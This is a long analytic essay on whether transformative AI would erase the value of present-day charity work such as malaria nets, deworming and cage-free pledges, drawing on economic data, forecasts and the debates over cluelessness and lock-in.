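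A much larger future economy does not by itself make gains made now negligible, though some people argue that it does. At Davidson's figure of 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy is about forty times larger than it was in 1900. If gains mattered less in proportion to the size of the economy, a child's death from malaria in 2026 would matter a fortieth as much as one in 1900, which hardly anyone believes. The argument seems persuasive mainly because income gains often do lose value, but they lose it because their recipients get richer.

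A better argument is that a donor could invest the money and give it later. If investments returned 30 per cent a year, $4,000 would become about $42,000 in nine years, enough to save ten children instead of one at today's cost of saving a life with bed nets. But waiting works only if children are still dying of malaria nine years later and nets are still a cheap way to save them. People in an economy that has grown tenfold might well have dealt with malaria already, and the child the donor could have saved in the first year would be dead.

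### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Coefficient Giving, a large funder, faced a version of this choice in July 2026, when it raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. AI played a part in the decision but wasn't the main reason for it, although people have cited it as a sign that short AI timelines now determine charity budgets.

The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its funds, and from other donors. If several rich funders will soon be competing for the same projects, the cheapest ways to save lives will run out sooner, so it makes sense to spend some of the money earlier, when each dollar does more good. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums. Coefficient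 Giving warned that the expected money depends on the value of some very volatile assets and might never arrive.

The possibility of transformative AI was a secondary reason. If people handle it safely, Coefficient Giving thinks it could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health donations. A funder with a fixed pot of money should then spend it sooner, while people still need the help. (A third reason was simply that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.)

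To spend more, Coefficient Giving had to accept less cost-effective projects. It halved the standard for its global health grants, so it will now pay up to $100 for each year of healthy life saved. Its example grants included vaccinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and antibiotics for infants in Burkina Faso, both of which can prevent deaths within a few years.

The reasons for spending faster are not fully consistent. Some of the new money is meant to help charities grow so that they can use even larger donations later, but AI might make those donations unnecessary.

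## Whether the growth would reach the people helped today

The growth version of the argument works only if the new wealth soon reaches the people whom earlier work helped. People who make the argument often omit this premise, but a boom in California could leave a farm labourer in western Kenya as poor as before.

New technology has usually taken decades to reach poor countries. Steam engines took about 80 years, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. AI is spreading faster. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, though using a chatbot doesn't give people a share of its profits. And Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) found that only 15.4 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used AI, against 27.5 per cent in the Global North, and that the gap was widening.

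### How the wealth could arrive

Cheap services might be the first benefit to reach the people helped today. The World Bank describes an AI maths tutor in Ghana called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. But a family with free tutoring still has to buy food, so services like this reduce the value of a pay rise only if the family would have spent the money on the same things.

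New medicines could help too, if somebody develops and delivers them. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1 per cent of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities. AI could make that research cheaper, but drug companies would still earn more from patients who can pay.

Delivery is harder to speed up. Kudymowa, in *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, argues that over the next two to five years AI should help clinics in poorer countries where they lack information, but it won't replace missing nurses or drugs. AI screening might find more patients than the clinics can treat. Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed up to $50 million, or at most $50,000 per clinic, to bring AI to 1,000 African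 clinics by 2028.

Rich governments and donors could also send money. Giving a billion people $1,000 each would cost $1 trillion a year, about a third more than the biggest American AI companies expect to spend on infrastructure in 2026. If rich economies grew tenfold, the same payments would be a tenth as large relative to their income. Growth would make ending poverty much easier to afford, but governments or donors would still have to choose to pay for it.

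Current proposals are far smaller. A blog post from the Center for Global Development (CGD) suggests that philanthropists spend $2.55 billion a year on health partnerships with committed governments, which would be $2.55 per person if divided among a billion people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether there will be enough good plans to absorb the new philanthropic money it expects.

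### Lost exports and lost taxes

AI could also take away income that poor countries already have. According to *AI could keep poor countries poor*, an essay on the EA Forum, every country that has sustained rapid growth since 1950 did so by exporting. South Korea began by exporting wigs and plywood, moved up to semiconductors, and raised its income per person from $100 to over $35,000 within a lifetime. Such countries could undercut richer ones because their wages were low.

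Low-wage workers might stay cheaper than AI, but perhaps not for long. According to the essay, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 10 to 50 a year.

Outsourced office work is the obvious place to look for early damage. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, based on the firm's workforce data, finds a worldwide decline in call centre jobs. In the Philippines, however, outsourcing firms employ more people than before. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that this growth doesn't rule out job losses from AI, because firms might have hired even more people without it.

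| Work | What has happened | Reason for caution | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call centres worldwide | Employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak | The decline began in rich countries | Revelio Labs |
| Philippine outsourcing | The industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023 and 80,000 in 2025 | Total employment is still rising | *AI could keep poor countries poor* |
| India's top IT firms | They hired about 600,000 graduates in the 2022 financial year and 120,000 in 2025 | Firms hired unusually many people after the pandemic | *AI could keep poor countries poor* |
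| The most exposed office jobs in South Asia | Monthly job listings fell by about 20% | These are a small share of all jobs | World Bank |
| One large freelance platform | Jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025 | Other studies find no effect on outsourcing, or an increase | World Bank |

Fortune reports a more optimistic argument from the economist Torsten Slok, who says that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, unemployment should be rising in the Philippines and India. Instead, between 2021 and July 2026 it fell from 9 to about 5 per cent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 per cent in India. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so unemployment would probably have fallen anyway.

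AI could also create export work by removing language barriers. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent.

The figures suggest that AI is reducing job openings for new workers more than it is putting existing workers out of work. That matters for deworming, because a child treated in 2026 will be looking for a first job in the 2030s.

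Most poor people don't do office work, so today's AI threatens relatively few of their jobs. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in rich countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The technology could make workers noticeably more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs, close to the 18.7 per cent for rich countries. But a sector with few jobs can add a lot to growth, as in Kenya, where knowledge-intensive services provided 2 per cent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 per cent of growth. The job estimates also cover only AI that works with text and images, while transformative AI might run robots that pick crops and sew shirts.

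The World Bank expects rich countries to gain more from AI in the near term, mainly because they use it more. In its most optimistic case for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but developing countries catch up more slowly. If those rates continued, developing countries' output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of rich countries, compared with 25 years without AI.

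When workers lose their wages, their government also loses tax revenue. Suppose an outsourcing firm replaces 1,000 workers, each earning $5,000 a year, with software from an American company. If the government taxed their wages at 15 per cent, it loses $750,000 a year. To replace that, it has to tax something else, such as the software or the American company's profits, and a weak tax office may find it hard to collect from a foreign company. The lost revenue might have paid for the clinics meant to deliver new medicines developed by AI.

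Poor countries supply some of the labour and minerals that AI companies need, but the companies' owners keep most of the profit. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled training data for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour, barely above the minimum wage of about $1.20.

### What keeps poor countries poor

In their Rethink Priorities report on AI and global health and development, written in the first half of 2026, Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson asked whether AI would remove the obstacles to development. They took three explanations of poverty from development economics and considered how AI would affect each.

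One explanation is geography, since heat, poor soils and diseases reduce what people in tropical countries can produce. Elsey and Emerson think AI is most promising for these problems, because it could help develop drugs, breed hardier crops and forecast the weather, but they doubt that these benefits would make whole economies much more productive. In East Africa, the mobile payment service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times, but there is much less evidence that it raised productivity across the economy.

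Other economists blame bad government. AI could help an honest tax authority catch fraud, but it could also help a dictator watch opponents. Elsey and Emerson are particularly worried about rulers no longer needing workers. Many governments improved partly because the elite depended on a productive workforce, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. If machines did the work, rulers would have less reason to pay for schools and clinics. Rulers could also live off minerals, since AI increases demand for them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries.

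The remaining explanation is that poor countries have too little industry. Factory work has been the most reliable way out of poverty, and automation could close that route before most poor countries have taken it. In Bangladesh, garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat.

In Elsey and Emerson's optimistic case, geography is the main obstacle, AI doesn't make governments much worse, and factory work remains available or something replaces it. They doubt all three. Although they give no probabilities, they think it more likely that AI brings real but partial improvements in health and farming, some governments become more oppressive, and most of the productivity gains go to economies that are already productive.

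Elsey and Emerson were mostly considering AI less capable than superintelligence, which limits how far their conclusion applies to the growth version. A superintelligence could presumably do the work of missing doctors and engineers. But it wouldn't make a selfish ruler generous, and if it obeyed that ruler, the ruler would be harder to remove. They were also asking how countries could become productive, whereas people can become rich without working in a productive economy if somebody sends them enough money. The growth version could therefore be right even if poor countries lost their export industries, but their people would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines.

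### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, published in June 2026, considers both outcomes. In one scenario, AI causes explosive growth and makes it technically possible to end global poverty rapidly, though nothing guarantees that the poor get a share. In another, AI "erases a rung" of the development ladder. Factories return to rich countries, AI takes over call centres and software outsourcing, and countries in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have large young populations but shrinking revenue from taxes on work. Coefficient Giving doesn't say which scenario is more likely, and doesn't expect applicants to know.

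One proposed project would study how a government with a weak administration might tax consumption or capital instead of wages. Another would examine whether grantmakers should give health more weight relative to income in a world with transformative AI, which is close to asking whether bed nets should gain priority relative to deworming. The call excludes ordinary AI tools for clinics and schools, which Coefficient Giving funds separately.

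Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on these projects, or 1 to 3 per cent of what it allocated to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. That seems a reasonable start in a field with few organisations, but the money is for preparing to share the wealth and is far too little to fund the sharing itself.

### Two villages

The value of earlier work depends on who gets AI's benefits first. Suppose a project brings electricity, schools and a clinic to a village in 2030. We can compare this connected village with the unconnected village, which is the same place if the project had never happened. D(t) is the difference between them in year t.

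Let the new services be worth one unit a year. Without transformative AI, the unconnected village would get them in 2070, so the project is worth 40 units. Now suppose that AI can provide further benefits worth three units a year to any village it reaches. If the connected village starts to receive these in year U, and the unconnected village has caught up completely by year C, then:

project's benefit = (C − 2030) + 3 × (C − U)

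The second part is zero if AI's benefits reach both villages at the same time or reach neither. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the order of events.

| What happens | Benefit of the project | Effect on the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transformative AI; the unconnected village gets services in 2070 | 40 | None |
| Fast sharing: both villages get everything in 2040 | 10 | Erased from 2040 |
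| Slow sharing: both villages get everything in 2055 | 25 | Shortened by 15 years |
| Slow sharing: AI's benefits reach the connected village in 2040 and the unconnected one in 2055, along with basic services | 70 | Grows |
| No sharing: AI's benefits reach neither village | 40 | Unchanged |
| No sharing, but anyone able to use AI can buy it cheaply: the connected village from 2040, the other from 2070 | 130 | Grows most |
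| No sharing, and lost taxes close the new services in 2045 | 15 | Ends early |

If the growth is shared quickly, the growth version is nearly right. The project still provides ten years of better lives, and the children its clinic saved are alive to benefit from the growth. Some of the schooling may also keep its value, because a payment in 2040 can't replace the schooling an adult missed as a child.

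The gain is larger when the project determines who can use AI. This already happens to some extent. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68 per cent had no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI.

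Skills matter even among people who have a phone. When small businesses in Kenya got advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp, those already doing well improved, but those doing badly got worse. The World Bank explains that the owners of struggling businesses were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

AI might also make such preparation less important. People who can't read can already get advice from some AI tools by voice call, and future robots might wire up a village in a week. If that happened in 2040, the unconnected village would catch up at once and the project would be worth only 10 units. So the gain grows only if, for a time, AI is useful to prepared people but can't, or doesn't, prepare everyone else. That period need not be very long. In the slow case where the connected village benefits first, the period lasts 15 years, and AI's benefits need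 to be worth only one unit a year, instead of three, for the project to keep its original value of 40.

If the three sharing cases in the table are equally likely, the project's expected value is 35 units, not much less than if transformative AI never came. But as the last row shows, the worst outcome for the poor might not preserve earlier gains. A village clinic that depends on government revenue from wage taxes could close if AI reduced that revenue, even if nobody in the village ever used AI.

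## Effects that may last but cannot be predicted

In the last example, the same village project was worth from 10 to 130 units, depending on whom AI's benefits reached first. Someone who has no idea which case to expect might give up on predicting the later benefits without believing that AI will erase them. In the debate about longtermism, "washing out" could mean either that effects disappear or that they can't be predicted.

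Suppose a campaign for hens has an equal chance of leaving the world after the transition 100 units better or 100 units worse. The effect is large either way, but its expected value is zero. If AI instead erases the campaign's effects, both its actual and expected effects after the transition are zero. In both cases, a donor should judge the campaign by what it does before the transition. So that advice could be right even if nobody dies, no benevolent AI fixes everything and growth stays at 3 per cent.

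In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney distinguishes the "control challenge", the possibility that even a perfectly informed person couldn't make a lasting difference, from the "epistemic challenge", the possibility that we just don't know which actions would make one. Research might answer the epistemic challenge, but it can't make an effect last.

### How noise shrinks a distant benefit

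Duncan Webb's model is about the epistemic problem. An altruist who cares equally about all times estimates a project's benefit in each future year t. The estimate, or signal, is the true benefit plus some noise:

signal(t) = true benefit(t) + noise(t)

The noise is as likely to be too high as too low, but its variance, f(t), grows with distance. Before seeing any signal, the altruist expects projects to make no difference on average, with true benefits spread around zero with variance v. If the benefits and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

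best estimate(t) = signal(t) × v ÷ (v + f(t))

When the noise is small, the altruist barely reduces the signal. When f(t) equals v, the altruist halves it, and when f(t) is nine times v, the altruist cuts it to a tenth.

Webb compares bed nets that seem to produce 100 units a year for 70 years with a project that seems to produce 50 units a year from year 200 to year 1,000. Taken at face value, the nets are worth 7,000 units and the other project 40,000. If the noise variance f(t) grows in proportion to time and equals v after 100 years, the estimates shrink to about 5,300 and 6,500. If it equals v after only ten years, they shrink to about 2,100 and 800, so the nets have the higher estimate. If the noise variance grows faster than in proportion to time, even a benefit that seems to last forever has a finite estimated value.

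Nobody knows how quickly this noise grows. Tarsney cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance within five years, though Tarsney notes that they stayed above it. Predicting what a project will change is probably harder, because it means comparing what would happen with the project to what would happen without it, and only one of the two will happen.

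The transition could also suddenly increase the noise. The earlier project produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, with a transition at the end of year 5. If the altruist keeps 80 per cent of the signal before the transition and 10 per cent after it, the estimate is (0.8 × 5) + (0.1 × 35), or 7.5 units. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction instead, the estimate was 36.5 units. The percentages for noise are invented, but unpredictability could clearly matter much more than a moderate risk of extinction.

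Webb's formula shrinks estimates towards zero only because the altruist starts by expecting zero. If we expect a saved child to have a good life, we should still expect that after seeing noisy evidence about the 2050s. The formula also fits lock-in badly, as Webb acknowledges, because the future may become easier to predict once the world has settled into a lasting state. Tarsney models such states by including a yearly chance of events that cancel the original effect. In this model, work on the far future often still has the higher expected value, though on some assumptions only because of minuscule chances of enormous benefits.

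### Counting only what comes before the transition

Vaintrob and West use a blunter rule and count no effects after the transition unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. Advocates' present methods rely on today's companies, governments and markets, but Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. They do see some chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's no more than the world of 1990 did. Both mostly think about AI rather than animal welfare, and they present the results of their two- or three-day sprint as best guesses.

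They argue that nobody should assume by default that McDonald's cage-free pledge will keep its value, though they don't claim the company will break it. In the comments, one of them pointed out that a rise of about 40 per cent in egg prices has been enough for companies to feel justified in abandoning pledges. A company run by robots in a radically changed world would find that even easier to justify. Farmers might also replace cages with something more profitable, and possibly crueller.

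Their allowance for AI cut the median life of such pledges from 37 years to nine. To make it, they redrew a curve that the researcher Saulius Šimčikas had made for Anima International, the charity that also asked for their review. Šimčikas guessed that the yearly chance of a pledge becoming irrelevant was 1.5 per cent until 2049, 2.5 per cent from 2050 to 2150, and 1 per cent after that. A median of nine years corresponds to a steady chance of about 7.4 per cent a year.

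A pledge probably loses less than three quarters of its value, even though the figure falls from 37 to nine. Šimčikas allowed for what would have happened without the pledge. The European Union might ban cages anyway, perhaps with a deadline around 2055, in which case many of the years that the new curve removes would have added little. The table assumes that a pledge makes its full difference for 30 years and none afterwards. The last row uses a cutoff that Vaintrob and West call viable but very simplistic.

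| Assumption | Median years of relevance | Expected impact, out of 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Šimčikas's yearly chances | 37 | 24 |
| A steady 7.4% a year | 9 | 11 |
| Only the first ten years count | 10 | 10 |

The allowance for AI cuts the pledge's value by about half, but it matters much less for work that takes effect quickly. One commenter calculated that a charity supplying equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter would keep 84 per cent of its estimated impact under a ten-year cutoff, because the equipment comes into use about a year and a half after a donation.

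Šimčikas's curve, however, forecasts erasure. It allows for extinction, the collapse of society, cultivated meat replacing conventional meat, and farmers breeding animals that don't suffer. In each case the pledge stops having any effect, good or bad. To count continuing effects as zero, Vaintrob and West must also argue that those effects could just as easily be harmful.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

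This argument works for purely accidental effects. A child saved from malaria might grow up to cure a disease or to start a war. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so we can ignore both.

But there are often specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and because those reasons differ, the effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. Greater concern for animals might lead people to build an AI that ends the use of cages. It might also lead them to build one that keeps a few humane farms open, or that protects wild habitats where most animals starve.

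In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that zero is as arbitrary as any other number in such cases. Each new consideration we discover would tip the balance, and we can't say which way the undiscovered ones point overall. DiGiovanni would therefore use a range. Suppose a campaign does 10 units of good before the transition and has an expected effect of anywhere from −50 to +50 units afterwards. If we treat the later effect as zero, the campaign is worth 10 units, so we should support it. With the range, its total value is between −40 and +60, so we can't say whether it is better than doing nothing.

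DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives nobody a justified reason to prefer any action to any other. Rules against lying and virtues such as compassion could still guide us. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2021) had already argued that deep uncertainty about indirect effects undermines many of effective altruists' usual priorities.

One response to this problem is "bracketing", or setting aside the effects we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. DiGiovanni accepts that this would arguably favour near-term causes. It would also support Vaintrob and West's advice without assuming that the unknown effects cancel out. But people disagree about how to do it. A competition that August for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni (Aldred and Tremlett,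 2026, *Results*).

An essay that shared second place proposed bracketing person by person, ignoring anyone for whom we can't tell which option is better. One judge replied that a donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which leaves us clueless about the balance. The other second-placed essay, by Magnus Vinding, suggested that preferences should come in degrees. One of its formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the campaign with doing nothing gives 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, a weak preference for the campaign. A score of 1 would mean that the ranges only just touched. This approach seems closer to how people reason than refusing to compare the options at all, but it still requires someone to choose the endpoints of the ranges.

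Others doubt that the problem should affect decisions. In the discussion of *Cluelessness*, one commenter argued that if no action is justified, people might as well do what they would have done anyway. Another replied that they would then be keeping their choice after losing their reasons for it. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 essay, argues on pragmatic grounds for setting the problem aside and preferring simple, robust arguments to elaborate ones. It seems reasonable for a donor to choose between charities based on their predictable effects, but this doesn't imply that the other effects will be zero.

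### When the stakes are enormous

An advocate might object that even a small chance of improving the future is worth pursuing. If factory farms survive the transition, there could be far more of them than today, so giving an AI some concern for animals would probably make no difference but might do enormous good.

Vaintrob and West reject this because the chance of doing harm is multiplied by the same stakes:

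expected later effect = stakes × (chance of helping − chance of harming)

Suppose a billion units are at stake, and a campaign has a one in a thousand chance of gaining them and the same chance of losing as much. Its expected later effect is zero. If the chance of gain is higher than the chance of loss by one in ten million, the expected later effect is 100 units, ten times the campaign's effect before the transition in the example above. If the chance of loss is higher by that much, the expected later effect is −100 units.

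So Vaintrob and West's reply depends on refusing to assume even a tiny advantage without a concrete reason for it. That seems right, because nobody can estimate these chances to within one in ten million. They would still accept a well-understood one in a million chance of doing good if there were no comparable chance of harm, so they don't object to small probabilities as such.

Good intentions alone aren't a concrete reason. One of the pair gave the example of the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which says that nobody may modify a being's genes in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. If that rule became permanent, it might stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain, even though it sounds friendly to animals.

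### Work on AI itself

Anyone who uses unpredictability as an argument against bed nets has to apply it to AI safety as well, as DiGiovanni does. The danger that AI will take control away from humans may be close, and preventing it would have a lasting effect, but we have only a vague idea of how a galaxy settled by humans would compare with one settled by AIs. It is also hard to tell whether a campaign about the dangers of AI will make companies more careful or attract more people to the race.

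AI safety fares better under Vaintrob and West's rule than under DiGiovanni's argument. Extinction is permanent, and lock-in is permanent or nearly so, which gives a specific reason to expect the effects of preventing them to last. There is also a case for AI safety that doesn't depend on the distant future, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a lot for the people alive today. We would still need good evidence that a project lowers the risk instead of raising it.

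A donor who ignores all effects after the transition can't then cite the trillions of people who might live in the future as a reason to favour AI safety. A fair comparison would weigh the people a project protects from AI against the people the same money could protect from malaria.

### Finding a specific reason

Of the four gains, the saved child has the strongest case for passing Vaintrob and West's test. Someone alive when the transition begins will still be alive afterwards unless something kills them, and this doesn't depend on any company, law or market surviving. A ten-year cutoff might suit a promise about eggs, but it makes little sense for a person because it would count only 14 per cent of a seventy-year life. We don't know how good the child's later life will be, but its expected value is positive if a good life is more likely than a terrible one.

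Any effect of deworming is very likely to be good, since extra pay rarely harms the person who earns it. The case against deworming must therefore rest almost entirely on erasure, the risk that the extra pay will stop mattering or never arrive.

It is hard to find a specific reason to expect a cage-free pledge to last. Laws might last longer. A commenter on Šimčikas's article mentioned an analysis of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This is good evidence that laws persist in ordinary times, but no state went through anything like the transition in those years.

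Changes in moral attitudes could have the largest lasting effects, but their direction is the hardest to predict. *Animals in AI transformed futures* considers efforts to improve how influential people, particularly in technology, see animal welfare. It identifies two ways these efforts could fail: the AI might not retain the values those people pass on, or the values might give priority to the wrong animals. Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about general values than about specific rules for treating hens. An AI that reasons well about morality could notice when a rule was hurting the animals it was meant to protect. But developers may train future systems in completely different ways, and then nothing that advocates teach today's models would carry over.

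## The argument that only extinction or utopia is possible

People who make the reset claim often combine its extinction and benevolent versions. AI will either kill everyone or solve everything, they say, so slow work achieves nothing whichever happens. The argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI arrives before most of the work's benefits do.
2. It leads either to extinction or to a utopia in which nobody needs help.
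3. After extinction, the earlier gain is worth nothing.
4. In the utopia, the earlier gain makes no difference.

The argument appeals partly because it doesn't require an estimate of the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent reaches the same conclusion as someone who puts it at 95 per cent. The donor in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist, reasoned that by 2040 they would either be dead or live in a world where nobody badly needed a donor's help.

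Even if extinction and utopia are the only possible outcomes, the argument fails for life-saving work, because a child saved by a bed net would be alive to enjoy the utopia. It does work for deworming, because the extra pay that deworming leads to would have no value after extinction or in a utopia where people already have everything. For gains of that kind, the argument depends on whether any other outcome is possible.

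### Why people expect only two outcomes

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives an extremely simplified version of the standard story among rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In this version, everyone dies if people build a very powerful AI before solving alignment, and the result is roughly utopia if they solve it first. A graph of how good the future might be then has one peak near zero and another near the maximum.

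The essay's author expects a future more like the present, in which many groups compromise. Weaker AIs will have changed the world before a superintelligence arrives, perhaps making it more resilient. AI could be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything. Alignment might be fairly easy, but people probably won't use it for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition. Humans and AIs may also find it easier to trade than in the standard story.

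In *Futurism Is Always Extreme*, Borretti (2026) argues that any model of how the world changes, if run forward until nothing changes any more, can only end in one of "two stable states: heaven and hell", meaning a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy or one that collapses to nothing.

This argument is about history's final state, and Borretti grants that such a model can't give dates. A child who takes a deworming pill in 2026 needs the world to stay ordinary from about 2036 to 2076 to collect the resulting pay rises as an adult. If civilisation reached utopia or extinction in 2200, that worker would still have collected all of them. There may also be more than two stable states. If AI could enforce one constitution for ever, as the research on lock-in suggests, it could enforce thousands of others, including mediocre ones.

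### Dickens's case against a middle course

In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens also sees only two plausible futures, but his are that AI progress slows, through natural limits or by choice, or that the world becomes radically strange. A strange world might be wonderful, empty or neither, so someone can agree with Dickens and still reject the claim that only extinction or utopia is possible. But he rules out a world where transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists.

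One of Dickens's reasons is speed. He quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's comparison with a person in England who lives through the 500 years from 1520 but experiences them as five. In the first year the official religion keeps changing, but daily life does not. In the fourth, railways, the telegraph, Darwin, cars and the First World War arrive. An AI working at a hundred times human speed could produce another 500 years of technology in about five. Dickens allows that it might take more time, because some work has to happen in sequence, or less, because the AI would be smarter as well as faster. He thinks a civilisation that could build self-replicating space probes would have no trouble growing cheap meat.

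His other reason is that AGI would not only speed up research but also do the work of campaigners, officials and business leaders. Even if AI never surpassed a person in the top 1 per cent of ability, he expects unemployment close to 100 per cent and the end of the present political order. Some animal advocates leave political upheaval out of their forecasts because nobody can predict it, but Dickens replies that assuming no change is also a prediction. He would sooner assume that the first superintelligence follows a written constitution and becomes a world government, which he thinks is unlikely but more likely than politics as usual.

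In the comments, Hazo objected that if AI is aligned, humans will still be around and have mostly the same tastes. Many people want their food to seem natural, and might find whatever a superintelligence invents even more off-putting than cultivated meat. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* has a fairly good answer, which is that people nostalgic for traditional meat would probably want animals grazing in open pastures. That would preserve some farming, but not much factory farming.

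Another commenter, titotal, thought Dickens was too confident about which inventions would arrive. Someone in 1965 would have been surprised by a future with powerful computers in every pocket but no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Dickens accepted that a person could reasonably leave AI out of their plans because it is too unpredictable, as long as they didn't also predict which technical problems it would solve.

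The most damaging criticism came from Hodz, who argued that AI might replace programmers and help every mathematician, yet remain poor at investigative journalism, laboratory work or nursing. Such AI could transform the economy without being generally intelligent. Dickens would have to count this as a slowdown, so his "slowdown" covers many of the middle cases he seems to exclude. Dickens answered that programming and mathematics are the skills needed to improve AI, so machines that had mastered them would soon overcome their other weaknesses.

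Recent events give some support to each of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of these famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis, arrived in November 2026. Yet American output per hour had risen by only 2.1 per cent over the previous year. AI can evidently become extraordinarily good at mathematics without quickly transforming everything else, though a year or two is too short to show that the gap will last.

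### The cases in between

Only two of the five worlds in Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* match the two-outcome argument. They gave no probabilities and noted that humanity could move from one world to another. Forecasters have since put odds on the five worlds on Metaculus (*Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, 2024) and Manifold (*Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*).

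| World | What happens | Metaculus, by 2050 | Manifold, by 2150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Fizzle | AI has no huge impact | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | AI brings great advances, but civilisation recognisably continues | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | AI does great harm, but civilisation recognisably continues | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | Autonomous AIs act as "benevolent gods" | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI causes extinction or something similar | 16.5% | 7% |

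The two extreme worlds add up to about 37 per cent on Metaculus and 45 per cent on Manifold, so forecasters on both sites think something in between is more likely than not. These forecasts are weak, because nobody can expect to profit from a bet that pays out in 2150, and people offered five options may spread their guesses across all of them. But they show that the two-outcome view is unusual even among people interested enough in AI to forecast it.

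**A slow or partial transformation.** Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how much experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have changed society by 2040. They gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact like electricity's, 24 per cent to one like agriculture's and 11 per cent to one like the rise of humans. The remaining 30 per cent was for an impact smaller than electricity's. Electricity changed almost everything, but people still earned wages and kept hens. However, experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecasts slightly.

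Much depends on what happens when AI improves AI, which *My AI Opinions* calls a blank spot because the process could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". The Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors found that forecasters' disagreement comes more from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how fast AI will progress.

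**Wealth that is not shared.** The same survey asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast that the richest tenth of Americans would own 75 per cent of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80 per cent in 2050, a level last seen in 1939. If wealth becomes that concentrated within the United States, a Kenyan worker has little reason to expect a share of it.

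Caleb Maresca raised this case with the biologist. If AI makes human work almost worthless, people's wealth will depend mainly on what they owned beforehand, and billions could need help. Maresca saw this as a reason to save money now and give it later. Jackson Wagner replied that saving for such a world is a bet on one quite specific future. Tristan Cook doubted that money would be useful at all after AGI.

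**Powerful AI that serves a few.** Wagner also imagined the leaders of an AI company giving everyone a pleasant life while keeping all the power. That would erase the gain from deworming, but how hens fared would depend on what the leaders cared about. Less generous rulers could leave poor people as poor as before, or worse off. There is little direct evidence on how likely these outcomes are. The nearest Metaculus category, AI-Dystopia, had risen to 26.3 per cent in a later reading, but it includes many other kinds of harm.

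**Lock-in of present conditions.** Dickens thinks McDonald's would disappear within a decade of transformative AI, because nobody had anything like it a thousand years ago. MichaelStJules answered that values change largely because older generations die and younger ones replace them. Ten years after a rapid transition, most of the same people would still be alive and have much the same tastes, and longer lifespans could preserve those tastes for longer. This is a plausible way for old habits to survive new technology, but it isn't evidence that anyone will make them permanent.

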